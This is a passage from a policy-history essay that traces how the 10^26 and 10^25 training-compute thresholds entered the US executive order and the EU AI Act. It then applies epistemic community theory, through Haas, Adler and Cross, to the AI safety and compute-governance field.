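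The drafters may have omitted the review for legal reasons rather than because they disagreed with it. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies, but stopping them from releasing a product would have required a different law, probably a new one. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that Alstott lacked influence.

The order's threshold for clusters was much higher than Alstott's. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put the speed of Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip, at 312 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand of them could perform about 3 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly a thirtieth of the order's threshold. Nvidia's newer H100 is about three times as fast at the same kind of arithmetic, so a cluster would still have needed about 100,000 of them. The order didn't specify a number format, so companies could reach the threshold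 with fewer chips by counting less precise arithmetic, which is faster. Even so, Alstott's rule would have covered many clusters that the order left out.

Section 4 does not include the safe harbour. The closest equivalent is in section 8, which required the health department to set up a system for recording errors caused by AI in medical care. That system covers only one industry and has little to do with the companies Alstott was discussing.

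Other people's proposals would also do fairly well in this comparison. In a July submission to the White House science office, CNAS (2023) proposed tracking powerful data centres, setting minimum security standards for them and checking their largest customers. This covers nearly all of Alstott's first recommendation, and CNAS sent it two months before he testified. Markus Anderljung and Tim Fist, who worked on the July paper, both listed CNAS among their affiliations. Egan and Heim (2023) made a similar proposal in October in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The gene synthesis idea was not new either, since the order told officials to build on existing government guidance.

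The order and the testimony have a lot in common, as the letter says, but much of what they share also appeared in a group of other proposals in 2023. The order left out the most distinctive parts of Alstott's testimony, the power to hold back models and the safe harbour.

### Credit for using compute

The idea of using compute to govern AI predates the 10^26 threshold by several years. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* traces it to 2020, when researchers from OpenAI pointed out that governments can count, track and inspect computer chips, unlike the other inputs to an AI model. The chip export controls of October 2022, which Buchanan worked on, put a similar view into practice.

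The order was the first actual example of a compute threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. But White House officials had already been making policy about computing power for two years when Anderljung and colleagues published their paper. Without the paper, officials would probably still have used compute to decide which models to cover, though they might have chosen another number or described the models as the July commitments did. Many people therefore share credit for the general approach, which developed over several years, but only a few were involved in choosing the number, over a few months.

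Heim and Koessler, who make the most detailed case for the approach, argue that training compute is the best available first filter. It rises with a model's abilities, is known before training begins, and is easy for a cloud provider to check without learning how the model works. A compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute will usually get a less capable model. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies.

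They think a model above the threshold should undergo tests of its abilities, and that the results, not compute, should determine the safeguards. They found the order largely consistent with this, since it mainly required reports. Their approval is not independent evidence that the drafters chose well, because both worked at GovAI, as Anderljung did, and Heim had given feedback on the 2023 paper.

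Critics object that the figure is arbitrary. In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quoted the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers to measure risk. A year earlier, Hooker had been one of 24 co-authors on the paper that suggested 10^26, so its author list should not be read as a list of people who supported the threshold.

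The objection is correct about the exact number. No experiment has found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations and are safe at 9 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. A model below the threshold could therefore outperform an unimproved model above it. They reply that such improvements tend to help large models too, and that governments can move the threshold as they learn more.

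A compute threshold can be a useful filter even if it doesn't mark the exact point at which danger begins. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who put the same figure in a bill, defended it as a way to exempt models that developers had already tested and found unable to cause critical harm. To do that, the threshold only had to be somewhere above the models of 2023. His defense therefore supports having a threshold more than it supports 10^26, since 5 × 10^25 would have worked nearly as well.

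The choice of 10^26 deserves less credit if the case for that exact figure is weak. With a threshold of 10^25, the order would have covered GPT-4 and a few other models immediately. Heim and Koessler wrote that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, and the order lasted only six months after that, so a threshold of 10^27 might have made little difference for finished models. It could have mattered more for companies' plans, because the order also required them to report the training they intended to do.

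Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, developers would go from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations to the threshold of 10^26 in about 14 months. The order required the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly, so its drafters evidently didn't expect 10^26 to be permanent.

### The number after January 2025

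When President Trump rescinded the order, other rules already used the number. A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) had introduced export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. The controls applied to closed models, whose weights were unpublished, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would drop the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the Commerce Department later denied plans to bring it back.

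The threshold lasted longer in the states. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, just over three months after Biden signed the order. The bill combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of at least $100 million, about what Anderljung and colleagues had estimated for that much compute. SB 1047 was vetoed, but 10^26 returned in his SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also uses 10^26.

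These later laws do not strengthen the case that 10^26 was the right number or that the paper was its source, because their drafters could copy it from the order. States that did so also spared companies from dealing with two definitions. But if the paper did supply the order's number, this copying greatly extended the paper's influence, because a choice that might have gone differently in the summer of 2023 became the standard within two years.

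The training that counts toward the threshold has also changed. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the main training run, because later adjustments usually added about 1% to the total. SB 53 also counts later training, including reinforcement learning, for which companies have since used much more compute. A model could therefore exceed 10^26 operations under SB 53 but not under Heim and Koessler's method.

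California also relies less on the threshold than the order did. SB 53 reserves its most demanding rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for going further and regulating large developers instead of particular models. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. Such rules would not depend on the size of any one training run, so they would avoid the problem of models that become dangerous with less compute.

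Trump's order of June 2026 also moved away from compute, by using tests of what models can do. Its provision for government access before release is closer to Alstott's proposed review than anything in Biden's order, although companies take part voluntarily and Alstott wanted the review to be mandatory. An analyst who relied on resemblance, as Cruz did in his letter, would have to give Alstott some credit for the Trump order too. A simpler explanation is that by 2026 models had become capable enough to worry officials who had never read Alstott's testimony.

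## Where the EU threshold of 10^25 operations came from

The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in President Biden's executive order. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model is an exception. The American order mainly required reports. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, was above the European threshold and below the American one.

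Three institutions negotiated the Act. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each take a position on the draft. All three then meet in "trilogues" to agree on a single text. Governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months each, and Spain held it in the second half of 2023.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal covered uses of AI and contained little about the models behind them. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. Parliament didn't adopt its position until June 2023, which gave it time to add rules for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

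### When the number entered the text

Under Parliament's text, a new AI Office would have issued guidelines on the "thresholds that qualify training a foundation model as a large training run" (quoted in Bas 2023, *RCG Position Paper*). The text gave no number, and developers who crossed the threshold would have had no extra duties. But Parliament adopted the text about three weeks before Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, so the published paper can't have been its source.

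At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested two tiers of rules, with basic good practice for foundation models and further duties, such as outside testing, for some of them. Open Future noted in *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) that this resembled its own July proposal. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, had published a blueprint for a tiered approach, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), less than a week before the meeting. Neither the resemblance nor the timing is good evidence that the Commission relied on either group's work, though both groups could cite them to claim credit for the tiers.

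On 17 October, thirteen days before Biden signed his order, the Spanish presidency proposed tying the upper tier to compute. Its note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), described "very capable foundation models" as those with abilities beyond the state of the art. Nobody had reliable tools to measure such abilities, so the note suggested using training compute instead. The threshold would match the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, but the note still gave no figure.

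Negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers at the next trilogue, on 24 October. Then France, Germany and Italy objected, and talks broke down on 10 November, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with binding rules only for how the models were used. The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept some binding duties but let companies rely partly on codes of practice.

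The earliest draft known to contain a number is in a Presidency note of 28 November, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). It put the threshold at 10^26, mistyped as "10~26". The threshold had fallen to 10^25 by 6 December, in the fourth version of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*. The negotiators reached final agreement on 8 December.

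| Date in 2023 | Text | What put a model in the stricter group | Compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament's position | No stricter group, only guidelines on large training runs | None |
| 2–3 October | Commission's oral proposal | Not settled | None |
| 17 October | Presidency note | Compute of the best models expected in 2024/25 | None |
| 28 November | Presidency note | Compute, or 10,000 registered business users in the EU | 10^26 |
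| 6 December | Compromise proposal, version 4 | Compute | 10^25 |

The Act therefore seems to have acquired a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as the American one, between 17 October and 28 November, and the negotiators cut it to 10^25 in the next eight days. It is less clear who chose 10^26. The December draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the number may have come from a Commission draft that the Presidency then passed on to governments.

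### Why the threshold fell

The other changes in those eight days suggest that the threshold was part of a bargain. In November the Presidency had said it would insist on updating the threshold through implementing acts, which give national governments more say. The December draft used delegated acts instead, as Parliament preferred. It also required developers of systemic-risk models to attack their own models to find flaws and to report energy use. In return, the draft no longer required developers to evaluate every general-purpose model, and it exempted open-source models from most of the rules. A lower threshold could easily have been another concession to Parliament, which had wanted stricter rules than the Council.

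There is also a more technical explanation. The October note was about models more capable than any then available, so a threshold of 10^26, which no known model had reached, suited it. But the November draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. GPT-4 clearly met that definition, although it was well below 10^26.

This mismatch mattered little while a model could also qualify by having 10,000 business users, as GPT-4 probably did. In December the negotiators made the number of users just one of several criteria that officials could consider when designating a model. A threshold of 10^26 would then have left no model automatically in the stricter group, and lowering it to 10^25 kept GPT-4 there. The lower threshold may have partly replaced the user test, in which case the law was less strict than the tenfold reduction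 suggests.

Neither the October note nor the November definition explains the choice of 10^25. People often say the Commission wanted to cover the frontier models of the day. The October note contains the clearest official statement of a similar aim, but it came from the Presidency and concerned models expected in 2024 and 2025. The November definition is closer, since it included the best existing models. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 would have covered much the same models, though perhaps with more argument over whether GPT-4 was just above or below it.

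### Proposals from 10^21 to 10^26

In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early account of the negotiations, Cornelia Kutterer says that a compute threshold entered the debate late and that negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. Kutterer also says that the "Center for AI Governance", presumably GovAI, introduced the idea of using compute to identify capable models.

The range comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which Kutterer cites, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. The Future Society doesn't name anyone who proposed 10^21. It was arguing for stricter rules, and its own cost estimates make 10^21 seem an odd threshold for them. It estimated that the chips for a model of 10^26 operations would cost about €1.36 billion and assumed that this cost rises in proportion to compute. A model of 10^21 operations would then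 need only about €13,500 worth of chips, which a university department could afford. Perhaps somebody suggested 10^21 to decide which models counted as foundation models at all.

Kutterer's source for the claim about GovAI is a 2022 paper on trends in machine learning, which measures how training compute has grown but doesn't propose a legal threshold. Lennart Heim, a co-author, worked at GovAI. The paper is good evidence that GovAI's researchers had helped make compute measurable, but not that GovAI was the first to suggest the approach to EU negotiators. An email, a meeting record or a submission to Parliament from before June 2023 would be much better evidence of that.

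GovAI's influence is still plausible, because Markus Anderljung, who led the July paper, worked there. Kutterer also quotes that paper's example of 10^26 and says that the EU adopted its "simple" approach, but notes that it is unclear how that figure relates to the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

Guillem Bas's position paper shows how an idea and a number can come from different sources. Bas wrote it in October for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a science-policy organisation that works on catastrophic risks. He cited Anderljung and colleagues on how to define frontier models, but suggested an initial threshold of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of their example. Seven models were then above that threshold, and he thought they might already pose enough risk to need special attention. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would include less risky models.

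Bas also expected the right threshold to change over time. It might need to fall as algorithms improved, or rise as officials learned to manage the risks of older models.

The Future Society also wanted stricter duties to begin at 10^24. Its study estimated that even the toughest rules under discussion would add 1.34% to the cost of developing a model of that size, and 0.07% at 10^26. The estimates were cautious in assuming San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one, but the official standards that would determine much of the cost did not yet exist. Two days after the deal, Hacker used the study to argue in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that 10^25 was too high and that the Commission should lower the threshold to 10^24, which would cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

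Companies mostly objected to using compute as a criterion at all. Google pointed out in an October lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), that two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer checks its data and tests the result. It preferred to judge models by their performance, as cars are judged in crash tests, but admitted that suitable tests were not yet well established. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and others, said there was no correlation between compute and capability. That goes too far, since even Google accepted that compute and capability were associated.

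European companies had little to lose immediately from any of the main proposals. The Future Society listed six private developers with models above 10^24 operations, five American and one Chinese (Baidu). Still, according to Stanford CRFM, a research centre that studies foundation models, the French developer Mistral complained loudly about the cost of compliance (2023). European developers may have been more worried about models they hoped to build later.

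By December the supporters of a compute threshold agreed on what to measure, but their proposed limits differed by at least a factor of 100. The final 10^25 was midway, in powers of ten, between the 10^24 that outside groups wanted and the 10^26 in the November draft. This is consistent with a political compromise, although negotiators could also have chosen 10^25 to keep GPT-4 in the stricter group. As with the American threshold, many people share the credit for using compute, but credit for the number 10^25 belongs mainly to whoever negotiated in those eight days.

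### The American order or the same research

The European idea of a compute threshold did not come from Biden's order, because the Presidency had proposed one thirteen days before he signed it. But the November draft, which appeared four weeks after the order, used the same figure, as we would expect if European officials had copied the number or wanted to match American rules.

The drafters could also have reached 10^26 without the order, since the July paper had already used it as an example. The Presidency's October approach gives a similar figure. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, which would take GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 in March 2023 to about 8 × 10^25 a year later and 3 × 10^26 the year after that. If the drafters had all three routes available, any one of them may have been enough to produce the figure.

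The October note attributed the use of compute to "very recent research" on language models but didn't name any. This supports the explanation that both governments drew on the same work. The choice of unit also supports it slightly, because the European drafts counted only floating-point operations, as the July paper did, and added their own definition of the term, whereas the American order also counted integer operations.

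A passage on systemic risk in the December draft is better evidence of American influence. It lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including lower barriers to making weapons and models "making copies of themselves". Much of the wording matches a code of conduct that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, which resembles the commitments AI companies had made to the White House in July. American language therefore seems to have reached the EU through the G7. But the list doesn't include the order's distinctive phrase about evading human control through deception, so it isn't evidence that the Europeans were working from the order.

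The most useful documents for settling where the number came from would be the Presidency's draft of 5 November, which Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) mentions, and the Commission's compromise of 19 November with its later versions. If a draft from before 30 October contained 10^26, the published order could not have been the source, although American officials might have shared the figure privately. A Commission memo recommending 10^26 to match the United States would be almost conclusive evidence that the figure came from there. A memo that calculated the compute of models expected in 2025 would favour the explanation based on common research.

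To explain the drop to 10^25, an investigator would need Parliament's reply to the November draft and a record of the ambassadors' discussion planned for 1 December. People can request these documents under the EU's access rules, but the institutions can refuse if disclosure would seriously harm their decision-making.

Even if the order supplied the November figure, the negotiators had abandoned that figure by 6 December. Any lasting influence the order had must have been on something else, such as making compute thresholds seem more respectable to doubtful governments. Any such effect was not immediate, because France, Germany and Italy kept objecting for weeks after Biden signed the order.

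### The threshold since 2023

In December 2023 The Future Society counted two models above 10^25, GPT-4 and an unconfirmed one from the American company Inflection. Hacker thought Google's Gemini and one or two others might also qualify. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a study written at GovAI, reported that about 30 publicly available models were above the threshold by April 2025. Only two were above 10^26.

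Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their forecast for 10^26 was 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. They projected total spending on compute and assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. Their database includes only models notable for reasons such as cost, use or performance, so it probably misses some.

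The 10^25 threshold covered fifteen times as many models as 10^26 in April 2025, but on the median forecast it would cover only about twice as many by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning report that the average model's training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer's models take 17 to 20 months to go from 10^25 to 10^26. The December change therefore mainly brought developers under the strictest rules about a year and a half sooner.

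The number of models above the threshold differs from the number the Act regulates. The Act doesn't cover models available only in China, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether it would cover image and video generators. Some models came out before the duties began to apply in August 2025. But companies that modify somebody else's model may become responsible for the result, which would add models that the forecast leaves out.

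The Commission kept the 10^25 threshold when it issued guidelines in July 2025. It also added a much lower threshold for deciding which models are general-purpose, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) describes. Models trained with more than 10^23 operations count as general-purpose if they can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The negotiators' draft of 6 December 2023 had already suggested a billion parameters as a sign of generality, so the lower threshold may also have originated in the final week of talks.

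The Commission's research service published an outside study of the 10^25 threshold in 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. Its authors included Heim and Jaime Sevilla, who had both worked on the 2022 paper that Kutterer cited. The Commission was clearly getting advice from these researchers by then, but the study does not show that they advised it in 2023.

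The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Kuśmierz argued in *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* that the Act was designed for rapid progress in AI. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but the threshold will cover more and more models that are no longer among them unless the Commission updates it.

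Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that would move with the largest training run, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. On their median forecast, this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. It would stay closer to the Act's definition, but developers would find it harder to predict whether a planned model would qualify, because that would depend on what competitors had trained. It would also release older models from the strictest rules as the frontier advanced, even if they were still dangerous.

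## Epistemic community theory

Some researchers, such as Lennart Heim, appear in the histories of both thresholds. Political scientists call a network of experts like this an epistemic community, and their theory of how such networks influence governments covers ideas, people and institutions together.

### Haas's framework

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) described an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, which give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces a problem and what would solve it. They also agree on how to test whether a claim is true, and pursue a common policy aim because they think it will make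 people better off.

Haas used two of these elements to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups:

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members don't share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share values** | Epistemic community | Interest group or social movement |
| **Members don't share values** | Academic discipline or profession | Legislators and government agencies |

Economists are a profession, for example, but the Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. Haas also expected members to withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, which an interest group would not do.

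Officials can normally rely on established procedures and political allies, but they turn to these experts when they don't understand a problem. When scientists first warned that industrial chemicals might be destroying the ozone layer, for example, officials could not easily tell which policy would work or who would gain from it. Often only a crisis makes them ask for help. Experts can then explain causes, point out links with other problems, help to draft a policy, and help a government work out its own interests. Haas emphasised the last of these because many theories of international relations assume that governments already know what they want.

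Officials may also consult experts for more cynical reasons, such as to justify a decision they have already made or to share the blame if it goes wrong. Haas thought that experts consulted for these reasons sometimes still moved policy towards their own goals.

An epistemic community's influence lasts if its members get posts in ministries, regulatory agencies or international organisations. Governments rarely reconsider old choices without a crisis, so a group that has helped to set procedures tends to keep its influence until a new crisis casts doubt on its advice. The number of such posts has grown. The average country had about 12 ministries in 1950 and nearly 18 in 1975. But this explanation fits permanent staff better than political appointees. Ben Buchanan left the White House when Biden did, while the AI safety institute at the US government's standards agency survived under new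 names.

### Ideas and their carriers

Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers". He compared the carriers to baggage handlers and to gatekeepers who decide which ideas enter an institution. In his view, an epistemic community is more than the ideas it promotes, because its members pass those ideas on together with their values and a political vision, which makes ideas and people a single cause.

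People can't act on an idea they have never come across, so an idea needs a carrier, but it may not need a particular one. If five advisers could each have explained the 10^26 threshold to the White House, removing any one of them would have changed nothing. Documents can also take over much of the carrier's role. Wyoming used a nonprofit's template word for word for its school guidance on AI, and could have done so without ever speaking to the nonprofit.

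Haas has a stronger case when the evidence is open to interpretation. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) describes her research on growth hormones for cattle, in which European and American experts interpreted the same evidence differently. Their governments used these interpretations to justify opposite policies, so it seems to have mattered who presented the evidence. However, each government may have listened to the experts who supported what it already wanted.

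Dunlop found that governments sometimes assemble the experts themselves. European leaders who already wanted a monetary union appointed the Delors Committee to work out how to create one. The committee's members had expertise, shared beliefs and excellent access. A map of their careers would therefore make them look very influential, even though they had not chosen the goal.

### Arms-control experts and the 1972 treaty

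*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), from the same special issue, is the best-known application of the theory to a dangerous technology. Emanuel Adler studied the American scientists and strategists whose ideas led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles.

The counterintuitive reasoning behind the treaty is that two hostile countries can both become safer by agreeing to remain vulnerable. A country is unlikely to start a nuclear war if its enemy could still retaliate. A good missile defence weakens that deterrent, because a country that can block most of the retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Its enemy, fearing this, might build more missiles or strike first itself. Most American military leaders found such theories odd.

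In Adler's explanation, American experts developed the theory, the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and the Soviet Union came to accept it. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders depended more than usual on abstract models.

The evidence for the first step is good. Adler cites reports by Albert Wohlstetter at RAND on how vulnerable bombers and missiles were to a surprise attack, along with memoirs, histories and correspondence with the economist Thomas Schelling, a leading arms-control theorist. Jerome Wiesner, who directed the staff of a government study of nuclear defence in 1957 and later became President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote that the study had convinced him that no defence could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war. He published this account seven years before the treaty, so he could not have adjusted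 his memory to fit the treaty's success.

There is also good evidence that the theory reached the government. By June 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was using it to argue against missile defences at a summit with the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. Here too the government had influenced who the experts were, since it had initially selected the members of Adler's community (Cross, 2013, *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*).

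The weakest step in this account is from the American position to the Soviet one. Soviet and American scientists met at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons and at a 1958 meeting of experts in Geneva, where Western participants often said they expected to persuade the other side by logical argument. The theory could reach Moscow through these meetings, but Kosygin still rejected McNamara's argument in 1967, when the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow and the United States had none. Three months later the United States announced that it would build its own, and Soviet leaders then became more interested in limits.

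Soviet leaders may have come to accept the theory, or they may have worried about losing an expensive race against better American technology. A government convinced by the theory should have been willing to limit defences even while it was ahead, so the timing favours the explanation based on self-interest. Minutes showing that they privately discussed the danger of a first strike, rather than the cost of competing, would be much better evidence for Adler's explanation.

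### When experts are persuasive

Cross condensed the findings of earlier scholars into five groups of conditions that make experts more persuasive. Applying them to two American proposals from 2023 shows how they can help explain success and failure:

| Condition | Reporting rule for large models | Licences for large models |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Yes, after ChatGPT | Yes, after ChatGPT |
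| Experts can reach decision-makers | Yes, partly through former officials | Yes, through many of the same people |
| They act early or on technical questions | Yes, the threshold was a technical definition | Partly, since licensing was also a major political choice |
| There are good data, and the proposal suits existing institutions | Yes, an existing law let the president demand information | No, it would probably have needed a new law |
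| Experts are more united than their opponents | Probably, since companies had accepted similar commitments | Less clear, since the industry was divided |

The reporting rule became part of Biden's order, but the licensing plan did not. Many of the same people supported both at almost the same time, so neither their access nor public concern about AI explains the difference. The available law and the size of the political choice explain it better. This comparison fits the political scientist John Ikenberry's finding, which Haas reported, that the British and American economists who helped plan the postwar economy could reach agreement only in areas away from the main political fights.

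Cross thinks that scholars have overrated uncertainty. Governments are always uncertain about something, and officials who invite experts after a crisis may still ignore them. Scientists disagreed for decades about whether a microbe or foul air caused cholera, and governments enacted the first international sanitary rules only after the scientists agreed in the late 1890s. On this account, the experts' agreement mattered more than the crisis, which had begun much earlier.

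Her own hypothesis is that a community's influence depends mainly on how united and professional it is. She proposes measuring this by how members are selected and trained, how often they meet and how good those meetings are, what professional norms they share, and how strongly they identify with one another. When their governments order them to oppose an existing consensus, for example, senior EU military officials often skip the meeting and send deputies to read out the instructions.

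This hypothesis is hard to test after the fact, because a researcher who knows that a group succeeded may be more likely to describe it as united. A better test would measure unity before the decision and include groups that failed.

### Expertise or bargaining power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) used the five conditions to examine campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019 on autonomous weapons, the ethics and safety of AI, and the conduct of technology companies. Belfield found that most of the conditions were favourable. For example, researchers had good access to executives and officials, and had become involved before governments settled on their policies.

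Belfield considered a second explanation, that companies listened to AI researchers because they were hard to replace. The two explanations are difficult to separate in the best-known case, Project Maven, in which Google supplied AI to the US military. In April 2018, 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Executives may have respected their employees' knowledge of AI, or they may have feared that the employees would leave. If knowledge was decisive, outside academics making the same arguments should have had almost as much effect.

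Belfield concluded that success depended on both a shared culture and the scarcity of skilled workers, and expected opportunities for influence to shrink as policies were settled and the subject became more political. A larger workforce might also be less united. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, citing global competition. Leading AI researchers were still scarce and very well paid, so a less united workforce and stronger global competition both seem better explanations than a loss of bargaining power.

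The study has limited relevance to the AI safety field because its "AI community" included people who campaigned about discrimination and working conditions and had no particular interest in catastrophic risk. It also had no comparison group of similar companies without activist employees. It is more useful for showing that experts can have influence for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

### Does AI safety meet the definition?

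Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had merged into one epistemic community. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Their study describes how these activities attract members and spread ideas, but it does not measure how much the members influence governments.

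Their account explains how the three channels become connected. For example, a student reads a book about the dangers of AI and joins an online forum, where other members suggest a career in AI safety. The student later takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers that forum members have posted. By then, an idea has helped lead the student to the job, and the student can bring that idea into the company.

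Ahmed and colleagues also discussed the Future Fund, which financed many of these activities in 2022 and closed after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The community survived, so it did not depend on that one donor. But other donors, including Open Philanthropy, were still paying for much of its work, so the episode doesn't show that the community could have survived without large donations.

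One definition of an epistemic community requires shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Haas's definition is stricter, and the AI safety field meets it only in part. Most members agree that preventing an AI catastrophe is extremely important, so they share some values. They also agree that advanced AI could cause great harm, but disagree about whether the main danger is people misusing AI or AI escaping human control. Their estimates of the chance of disaster range from a few per cent to more than 90%.

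Safety researchers also lack settled tests of validity. They often have to show that a system will never do something, which is harder than showing that it can. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers, none of which cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Researchers could all agree that replication is valuable and still not do it, so the result is better evidence of weak practice than of disagreement about standards. They disagree more deeply about how much thought experiments about future systems should count as evidence.

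The field is most divided over policy. In 2023, some members called for pausing the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, while others worked for the companies training them.

The definition fits the smaller group of researchers who want to use computing power to govern AI. They believe that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, they can test this by measuring both, and they want governments to use compute to decide which models to regulate. They are to AI safety roughly what Keynesians are to economics. They disagree about details, and the limits they proposed for the EU differed by a factor of at least 100, but Adler's experts were also a collection of factions with common rivals.

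But if shared rivals are enough, almost any alliance of experts could qualify. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but very few had checked whether a group met all four parts of the definition. Most used the term for any group of experts who advised a government. As a result, the whole AI safety field may get credit for something that a few computing specialists did.

### Rival accounts

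Even a group that meets the definition may have little effect on policy. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at William & Mary, Daniel Kalish (2025) compared case studies of the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 to examine why the AI safety movement had failed to achieve lasting influence in either country. Kalish concluded that the movement had many features of an epistemic community but that great-power competition had limited its effect. In the United States, early interest in safety rules under Biden gave way to deregulation. In China, experts gained roles in official institutions and the state supported principles for AI ethics, but national security and ideological conformity took priority in policy.

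The conclusion about the United States now looks too strong. California and New York adopted laws for the most advanced models later in 2025, and President Trump's order of June 2026 gave the government voluntary access to new models before release. The movement may not have caused these measures, but competition with China didn't prevent them. The 1972 treaty also weakens Kalish's argument, because the two countries that signed it were rivals too. Perhaps the difference is that each could already destroy the other, whereas governments competing over AI may still hope to win.

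Kalish's comparison would be more informative if it included a country with fewer leading AI companies to protect. The EU, which has fewer, adopted stricter rules than the United States, as this explanation would predict. But the EU also tends to regulate other industries more strictly, and France and Germany resisted some of the rules.

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith offer a different explanation, based on advocacy coalitions. These are alliances of officials, campaigners, journalists and researchers who share basic beliefs about policy and work together for a decade or more. Coalitions learn from evidence, but mostly about details, and seldom give up their basic beliefs. Major policy changes usually follow an outside event, such as an election, that gives one coalition an advantage over another.

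John Kingdon's theory of policy windows puts more emphasis on timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described problems, proposed solutions and political conditions as three streams that develop largely separately. A window opens when a problem becomes urgent or politicians become willing to act, and people with a proposal ready can then attach it to the problem. The window may close before anyone can develop a better proposal.

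Company interests are a further possibility. Firms may accept rules that cost them little and resist the rest, whatever experts recommend. The five explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Officials of different parties follow the experts, and the advice changes when the evidence does |
| Advocacy coalition | Policy reverses when the other side takes power, even without new evidence |
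| Policy window | Governments adopt whatever proposal is ready soon after a shock |
| Company interests | Rules stop where they would become expensive for leading firms |
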